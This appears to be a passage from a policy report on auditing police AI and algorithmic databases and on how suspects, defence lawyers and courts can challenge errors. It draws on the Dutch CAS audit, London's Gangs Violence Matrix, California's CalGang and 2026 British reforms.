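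The register's coverage has been poor. Seventy public bodies reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), and only 5% of those systems were in the register. The police had the most systems, 23. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

Britain started later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a 2024 information request listed two police records under the national transparency standard, which was not mandatory for police. When the government launched its national centre for police AI in June 2026, it promised a public registry, with a first version by the autumn (*PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*). According to an official factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the registry will cover what each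 tool does, why forces use it, its risks, and how forces reduce them.

According to the factsheet, disclosure should also follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch's *England and Wales* notes that forces could therefore withhold entries to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security. Completing the registry appears to be voluntary, although the government has warned that it will act if chief constables do not comply. The rules may change, since the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), opened on 25 November, covers what governance police technology needs.

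Ethics committees see more than the public does. The West Midlands committee meets in private every three months but publishes most of its documents. It also keeps a tracker of each project with members' questions and recommendations, which an auditor could use to check whether the police followed the advice. But the committee works from briefings by the force's own data lab and the officers responsible, so it mostly examines what the police propose to do. The favourable study by Oswald and colleagues should also be read with some caution, because Oswald has chaired the committee since it began. *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that Cambridgeshire is also due to have a panel of independent experts.

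### What auditors have found in working systems

The best-documented audit of a police algorithm concerns the Dutch Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast where and when crime was likely. Its history shows how slowly an audit finding can take effect, although CAS did not extract data from text. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined CAS and eight other algorithms, chosen because they were in use and likely to affect the public. Six of the nine failed to meet basic requirements that the national auditors had drawn up in consultation with government bodies.

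CAS was one of the six algorithms that did not meet basic requirements, partly because the police did not check it for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they could not have filled in the "who used it" field of an audit record. The auditors called the police response to their findings particularly worrying (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022)).

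The police stopped using CAS in December 2025, three and a half years later. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), the justice minister told parliament that the system's exact operational value had been unclear, that it no longer met current standards, and that fixing it was not worth the effort. The minister added that the police had received expressions of concern but no indication of actual discrimination. This is weak reassurance, because in 2022 nobody was checking the system for bias.

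The public entry for CAS also differs from the minister's account. The minister told parliament that forecasts were based on the number and type of reported offences. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* also lists the number of known suspects living nearby. This matters because who the police suspect depends partly on where they already look. Without this entry, an outsider could not have spotted the discrepancy, though it gives no error rate.

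The Netherlands Court of Audit's *A serious case* (2026) found that the police had no information on the outcomes of 11,500 major investigations, because the system that registers them cannot produce it. An auditor could trace a link into one of those investigations, but could not establish across the whole force whether such links had helped. *De politie has to show restraint, but seems to be unable* (2026), by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, states that none of the police's 36 most sensitive applications meets Dutch privacy and security standards. It gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how serious the failures are.

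DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that inspectors found the Dutch probation service's risk assessment system, used in some 44,000 cases a year, was wrong 20% of the time. None of these audits measured how accurately software reads police reports.

In England, journalists and campaigners have done some of the work of inspectors. According to Cardoso, reporters found that a predictive database in Bristol held data on more than 90% of the city's population.

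### Secrecy and vetted auditors

Police have good reasons to keep some records secret. The audit record for one link could identify an informant, warn a suspect or expose a victim. A detailed list of software weaknesses could help someone attack the system, and a gang that knew which words a tool searched for could avoid using those words. Suppliers also want to protect their products from competitors.

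These reasons are much stronger for case records than for descriptions and error rates. A burglar gains nothing from knowing that a model misses almost half of the links between people and places. The Dutch police have published the training dates and region of their sextortion classifier, so they evidently don't consider such details too sensitive to release.

Maoro and Geierhos take up the legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu's proposal for third parties to act as trusted intermediaries who inspect a system before use and can challenge its decisions afterwards. Britain already has a similar arrangement for covert surveillance. Inspectors working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner read files that the public never sees, and the commissioner publishes an annual report.

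A vetted auditor may still lack independence. The government has promised independent tests of police AI for accuracy and bias, but it has also told PoliceAI to help forces adopt the technology rapidly. Statewatch reports that the head of the College of Policing, which hosts PoliceAI, wants it to test tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing". According to the factsheet, PoliceAI will not make ethical judgements about whether a force should use a tool. Someone else would have to audit how forces use the software.

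That auditor should choose the sample, query the logs directly and decide what to publish, leaving out only details that would cause specific harm. The auditor could then report that 24 of 300 sampled weapon links were wrong and that officers had acted on nine of them, without naming the Crown, the caller or either man.

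## Giving suspects, defence lawyers and courts a way to challenge

Even if an auditor establishes that officers acted on a false link, the man they acted against may never hear of it. Suppose the merged Mill Street record, which wrongly gives Male 1 the taller man's knife, reached a patrol briefing. Ten days later, two officers recognise Male 1 outside the Crown, search him, find nothing and let him go without charge. To correct the record, he has to learn that software contributed to the search, obtain the record, show that it is wrong and reach someone who can change it. The correction then has to reach everyone who relied on the error.

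### Learning that software was involved

In England and Wales, an officer who searches someone on suspicion must state the grounds, and the person has three months to ask for a copy of the search record. Male 1's copy might give the grounds as "intelligence that subject carries a knife". He would know that the police hold intelligence about him, but not that a program made the link. The two officers may not know either, since a briefing slide is unlikely to show how its contents were produced.

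The British safeguards for automated decisions probably wouldn't help Male 1, because an officer decided to search him. His lawyer could look for the software in a public list, but Statewatch considers it highly likely that police use AI tools that researchers have not documented. If the police had watched him covertly instead, he would not even have a search record to start from.

### Obtaining the record

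Male 1 can make a subject access request, which asks the police for the personal data they hold about him. British police normally have a month to reply. They may withhold data where this is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid obstructing an inquiry or to protect somebody else's rights. In June 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, served London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) with enforcement notices over delays in answering these requests. Computer Weekly reported that more than a year later the Met had 662 requests waiting, 280 of them overdue.

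A request can also fail because staff will probably look him up by name, and the Mill Street log identifies him only as "Male 1 (black jacket)". If the software has matched that entry to another man, looking up his name will miss it. He should therefore also give the date and place of the search, so that staff can trace the briefing and the link from the search record.

Even a full reply to Male 1 may leave out the words he needs. "Caller thinks the taller male had a knife" is information about the caller and the taller man, so careful staff might black out the whole sentence to protect both people. Male 1 would then receive "Male 1: knife" without the evidence against it. It would be better to hide the caller's details and leave the sentence.

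### When somebody else has to look

If the police refuse, the Law Enforcement Directive lets people in the EU exercise their rights through the national data protection authority, and Britain has a similar route. The authority examines the file and must tell the person at least that it has made the necessary checks and that they can go to court. Male 1 might therefore get a letter confirming the checks without learning whether the file mentions a knife. In November 2023, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened this route by ruling that the authority makes a binding decision when it closes such a check, which the person can challenge in court.

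Indirect access works better for errors that an official can find in the records than for errors that only outside evidence would reveal. An official who compares the link with the log can see that the caller was talking about the taller man. But the official cannot know that a bus driver remembers Male 1 getting off at 2325, and Male 1 has no reason to mention it if nobody has told him that the time matters.

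A *special advocate* has the same difficulty. This is a security-cleared lawyer who sees secret material and argues on behalf of a person who may not see it. British courts use special advocates in closed hearings, mostly about immigration and national security. After reading the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with the person without permission. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects who had not been convicted, must at least learn enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. A special advocate could be good at finding extraction errors, because the source text is often enough to reveal them. But a person can have a special advocate only if there is a court case, so someone whom the police searched and let go would not have one.

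### Proving the error and getting it corrected

Huang and Grote observe that the decision subject has to detect the error in an individual decision. With the log, Male 1 only has to point to the words "taller male". Without it, he has to prove where he was, perhaps with camera footage that the pub overwrites after a few weeks. Even proof that he arrived at 2330 would do little to refute a record that simply lists a knife among his belongings.

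Huang and Grote suggest letting people run a limited number of their own test cases on a model. A defence expert could submit the Mill Street log with the second "black jacket" removed, then with the two men's descriptions swapped. If the software still assigned the knife to Male 1 both times, it would probably be wrongly merging other people too. Limiting the number of tests would make it harder for a gang to work out which wording the software misses.

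Male 1 also has to choose the right procedure. A complaint about the search will lead the force to examine the officers' conduct, which may have been reasonable if they relied on an apparently sound briefing. A request for correction goes to staff who can change the data, though they may hesitate to overrule the intelligence unit. They may reply, correctly, that the log accurately records what the caller said, but that doesn't show that the link is accurate, so he should ask them to correct the link. If the police cannot establish whether disputed data is accurate, the law allows them to restrict its use instead of deleting it. If they refuse altogether, he can complain to the ICO or ask a court for an order.

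### Copies and conclusions

European and British law require a police force that corrects personal data to tell the recipients, who must then correct their own copies. The force can do this only if it has recorded who received the data. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for a huge increase in data sharing between forces, which would create many more copies.

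The duty covers data more clearly than the conclusions people draw from it. Suppose an analyst used the knife link to support a hypothesis that Male 1 supplies weapons, and a neighbouring force copied the chart. Correcting the link removes one line from the chart but leaves the hypothesis in place. The hypothesis may even look stronger, because the file now contains a report that officers searched Male 1 for a knife outside the Crown. That report looks like separate intelligence, although the original error led to the search. The force would have to ask whoever drew each conclusion whether it still stands without both the link and the search, and record the answer.

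### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

Police databases of suspected gang members show what can happen when people have little chance to contest an entry. The people listed in them face the same obstacles as Male 1, although the databases do not measure the errors of extraction software.

The Met introduced its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the previous year's riots. According to the Metropolitan Police, each person received a score based on violence and weapons offences and on intelligence, including about access to weapons, and the score determined a red, amber or green grade. A false link to a knife could therefore have raised somebody's grade. The Met required reliable intelligence from more than one source that the person belonged to a gang. Ffrench and Whitfield (2024), in *Escaping the Matrix*, describe the criteria as vague and the database as a spreadsheet of names, often based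 on unreliable information. Both are critics of the Matrix, and Ffrench founded UNJUST UK, one of the parties that later took the Met to court. They report that about 79% of the people listed at any time were Black.

The ICO investigated in 2018. Its *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* says that the database had a valid purpose but that the Met used it unlawfully, because it did not properly separate victims from offenders and shared the data too widely. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reports that the ICO also found there had been no effective central oversight or audit for several years. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people whose names the Met had removed and continued to monitor them, so removal did not necessarily end the effects of being listed.

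At that time, people had no procedure for challenging an entry on the Gangs Matrix. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* reports that many learned by chance that they were listed, for example at a job interview. Ffrench and Whitfield quote two cases from a 2018 Amnesty International report. In one, a young man lost his college place after the college learned that the police had listed him. In the other, a family received a letter threatening eviction unless their son ended his involvement with gangs, when he had been dead for more than a year.

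When people asked the Met whether they were on the Gangs Matrix, its policy was to "neither confirm nor deny". The musician Awate Suleiman tried for over 30 months to get an answer. According to Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), he learned that he was not on it only after starting legal proceedings.

Suleiman and UNJUST UK brought their case with Liberty's help, and the Met settled it in November 2022, days before the hearing. It conceded that the Matrix had breached the right to private life, because the Met had no clear, published and enforceable policies for it until 31 October 2022 and could not show that the interference was proportionate. The settlement introduced several procedures:

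- The Met must tell people who ask whether they are or were on the Matrix, unless a statutory exemption applies.
- If it refuses, it must tell them that they can complain to the ICO, and must give the ICO its reasons in that case.
- It had to inform partner organisations about the people it had removed.

The available figures show how many people came off the Matrix, but not how many did so by challenging their entries.

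| Occasion | People removed |
|---|---|
| Regular removals from 2012, by the Met's count | More than 4,000 |
| After the ICO's enforcement notice | 374 |
| As the 2022 court case approached | More than 1,100, nearly two-thirds of the list |

The first row may include people from the second. The last figure comes from Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. The Met removed nearly two-thirds of its entries when a court was about to examine them, so its regular reviews had probably been too lenient.

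The Met argued that the Matrix saved lives. Among 7,000 people who had been on it, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before the people were listed, fell sharply while they were on the list and fell further after they were removed. But police tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Suleiman acknowledges that the mayor's researchers say they accounted for ageing. Even if the Matrix reduced violence overall, that would not show that any particular entry was correct.

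The Met stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024. It first proposed to delete the data within three months, but after UNJUST and Liberty objected, it agreed to wait a year. A minister confirmed that the Met deleted the data on 13 February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Gangs*, 2025). Deletion stopped the police from using the entries, but it also removed the Met's evidence of who had been listed and which organisations had received their details. Someone who was on the Matrix and now finds an old gang label in a housing file can no longer find out from the Met where it came from.

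The Met's replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people by their offences, and the Met does not share it with partner organisations. In March 2024 it covered 1,413 people, 942 (67%) of them Black, according to figures the Met released under freedom of information law. Local police units had asked the Met to remove five people, and it had removed all five. Police officers made those requests, so they are not evidence of how likely a listed person's own objection is to succeed. StopWatch, a group that campaigns on stop and search, notes that the police still do not tell people they are listed.

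### California's CalGang

Police agencies across California share a database called CalGang. In August 2016, when it held records on more than 150,000 people, the state auditor examined 100 of them at four agencies. The agencies lacked adequate support for including 13 of the 100, and for 131 (23%) of the 563 individual grounds, such as wearing gang clothing or admitting membership. Elsewhere in the database, the auditor found 42 people who were apparently under a year old when police entered them, including 28 recorded as having admitted gang membership. Presumably someone had mistyped their dates of birth and nobody had noticed the errors.

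California had required police to notify children and their parents since 2014. The auditor checked 129 children's records and found that agencies had failed to give proper notice for more than 70% of them. A right to notice therefore needs its own audit, because people who never receive a letter cannot complain that it is missing.

From 2017, the state extended notice to adults and allowed people to contest an entry, first with the agency and then in court. The agency must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. But the judge considers only the agency's stated grounds and the documents the person has already given the agency, so someone who did not know what to submit at the start has little chance to add it later.

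Notifying one person can still help expose a much larger problem. In early 2019, a mother in Los Angeles received a letter saying that police had identified her son as a gang member. She complained to a supervisor, who compared the officer's paperwork with body-camera footage and found inaccuracies. The police department investigated whether other officers had falsified records of street encounters, and in July 2020 the state attorney general barred agencies from using the department's entries in CalGang. The letter led to this discovery because the mother knew something the police did not and the supervisor checked the footage.

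### Whether notice exposes sources

The main police objection is that notice can warn suspects and endanger informants. If only three people knew that a man kept a knife under his car seat, telling him that the police know about it could identify the source. A further justification for a "neither confirm nor deny" policy is that if a force tells everyone who isn't on a list that they aren't, anyone who is refused an answer can guess that they are. The force can avoid this only by giving nobody an answer.

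The London settlement requires the Met to consider each request separately. According to the wording Ffrench and Whitfield quote, withholding the answer is likely to be strictly necessary only to protect a source or avoid revealing one. A refusal still reveals that the police suspect the person, though it does not identify a source, and a man whom officers have searched five times probably already thinks they suspect him. Suleiman waited over 30 months to learn that no entry existed, so in his case secrecy protected neither an informant nor an investigation of him.

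Delaying notice answers much of the objection that it could compromise an investigation. German law requires the authorities to notify people of covert measures such as telephone tapping once this no longer endangers the investigation or anyone's safety. If they postpone notice for more than 12 months after the measure ends, they need a court's approval. California's rules on CalGang also allow police to withhold notice that would compromise an active investigation. Neither rule helps someone under an investigation that never formally ends, so an intelligence unit would need a fixed date for reconsidering each postponement.

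A force can also disclose an error while protecting the source. It could tell Male 1 that its software had confused him with another man, that he had appeared in a briefing as a knife carrier, and that it had corrected the record, without identifying who rang the police.

### What the defence receives

If the police charge Male 1, he gains new rights. Suppose the officers who searched him for a knife found cocaine instead. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. The link and the log might qualify, because he could use them to argue that the officers had no proper grounds for the search. But the prosecution can prove its case with the cocaine and the officers' evidence, without mentioning the software. The police may also list the intelligence as sensitive, and a judge can allow them to withhold it in the public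 interest.

Some leads never reach the file. In 2013, Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to conceal its tips and recreate the investigative trail from other sources. A defence lawyer reading such a file would not see that the original tip was missing, and so would not know to ask about it.

Courts can order disclosure of a lead even if prosecutors do not rely on it as evidence. In *State v. Arteaga*, a robbery case from 2023, police had found the suspect through facial recognition and then shown his photograph to witnesses. A New Jersey appeal court ordered the state to give the defence details of the software, including its error rates. The reasoning seems to apply equally to text extraction. If a false link led police to show a witness Male 1's photograph, the reliability of the link would bear on the identification. But his lawyer would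 have to know about the link to make that argument.

Thorne lists questions that a defence lawyer may ask:

- Was AI used, and what information did it receive?
- What did it produce?
- Did someone check every claim against the original evidence?
- Did anybody add, remove or alter anything?
- Is there a complete record of the exchange?

Thorne also warns that asking the AI to explain its answer is no substitute for that record, because the software may simply generate the explanation. In *R v Gibson*, the case of the victim statement written with Copilot, the court could see the officer's actual instructions. Dolan and Hill report that the officer asked for a statement that would meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guidelines. Without the instructions, the defence could have argued only that the statement read like advocacy. The court also said that officers should never produce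 witness statements like this and that nobody should rely on one in a criminal case.

Reforms announced in July 2026 also allow the police to use AI to choose what the defence sees. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* reports that an average fraud case contains over four million documents. At a minute each, one person working full time would need almost 40 years to read them, so the case for software is strong. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, objects that prosecutors will have official approval to identify relevant and disclosable material without any human review. A program that ranks documents by how strongly they suggest guilt could place "No knife found" near the bottom. Prosecutors could give the defence the search instructions and have a person read a random sample of the rejected documents.

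### Testing machine output in court

Different rules would apply if a prosecutor put the chart itself before a court. Under section 129 of England's Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine-generated statement depends on information that a person supplied, a court can admit it as evidence of a fact only on proof that the information was accurate. "Male 1: knife" depends on what the caller said, so the prosecution would have to prove that the caller was right, and could not do so with the log alone.

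The rule is less helpful against an error in the software. After Parliament repealed an earlier reliability test in 1999, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless evidence showed otherwise. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters in cases that relied on the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The presumption is a poor fit for language models, because a model can work as designed and still treat two men as one person.

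In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to Rule 702's standard if a human expert giving the same evidence would have to meet it. The party offering the output would need to show that it would help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

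The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. Only the Justice Department voted against publication. The proposal is not in force and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. Even then it would not cover most intelligence work, because the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply when a judge issues a search warrant or decides on bail. An extracted link could therefore help to justify searching Male 1's home without passing the test required at trial.

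### The June 2026 pause

In June 2026, police in England and Wales were told to stop some uses of generative AI while they were still adopting it. IBTimes UK, citing the *Financial Times*, reported on 8 June that several forces had begun using commercial tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before the tools had been fully assessed. It described the instruction as an order, but Police Professional's *AI to play bigger role in efforts to tackle court delays* (2026) describes it as advice to pause some uses while standards and safeguards are developed.

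The difference matters because the government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, leaves decisions about AI to each force's chief officer. The factsheet came out on 9 June and does not mention the pause. Neither does NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), the police chiefs' announcement of the PoliceAI launch a day later. The closest thing to an official explanation is a remark Thorne attributes to Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, that forces need to slow down and make sure these systems have been properly assessed. A defence lawyer who wants to know whether a statement broke the rules should therefore ask the force for the instruction it received and the date it complied.

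The pause covers only some uses of commercial tools in criminal justice work, so it may not apply to a program that draws intelligence charts. PoliceAI is also going ahead with its own tool for preparing and checking case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

The allegations in Derbyshire, where an officer is under criminal investigation over AI-generated evidential material, show how late the defence may hear of a problem. *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* (Murphy-Johns, 2026) reports that prosecutors were "engaging with" defence teams and courts in cases that the conduct may have affected. According to Thorne, several rape convictions are under review. The officer has not been charged. If the allegations are true, victims may have to relive those cases in court because of the AI-generated material.

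### Challenges by groups

Suleiman had no entry in the database, so he could not have won a case about an entry's accuracy. But he and UNJUST could challenge the database as a whole, and they obtained removals and procedures that no single listed person had been able to secure.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines 43 disputes and finds a similar division of labour. Affected individuals usually act after suffering a harm they can identify, by filing a complaint or lawsuit. Public-interest groups support them or take up harms that are too widely spread for one person to prove. Employees and professional bodies sometimes object before any harm occurs. Regulators can also be in the weaker position, as when the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which had no establishment or assets in the EU, did not comply with European fines.

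The institutions respond in six ways: they deny responsibility, deny or play down the harm, restrict the means of challenge, defend the algorithm, avoid scrutiny, or make concessions and delay. In the dispute over the Matrix, for example, the Met refused to confirm entries, defended the tool as life-saving, and promised a redesign shortly before the hearing. The study draws on well-documented, high-profile cases, so it is a better guide to how such disputes unfold than to how often ordinary people win them.

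Its advice fits the London case well. It recommends that challengers frame a dispute around procedural rights instead of arguing only about the technology, and the Met's concession concerned missing policies rather than a faulty score. It also advises them to treat implementing a victory as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. UNJUST and Liberty had to keep up that pressure when the Met proposed to delete the Matrix data within three months.

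Pooling cases is probably the most useful thing a group can do about extraction software. A solicitor with one client in Male 1's position sees a single mistake, which the force can correct and call a fluke. If a dozen solicitors find the same kind of merge in their clients' records, they can ask the ICO to make the force recheck every merge that version of the software made, including those in the files of people who have no lawyer.
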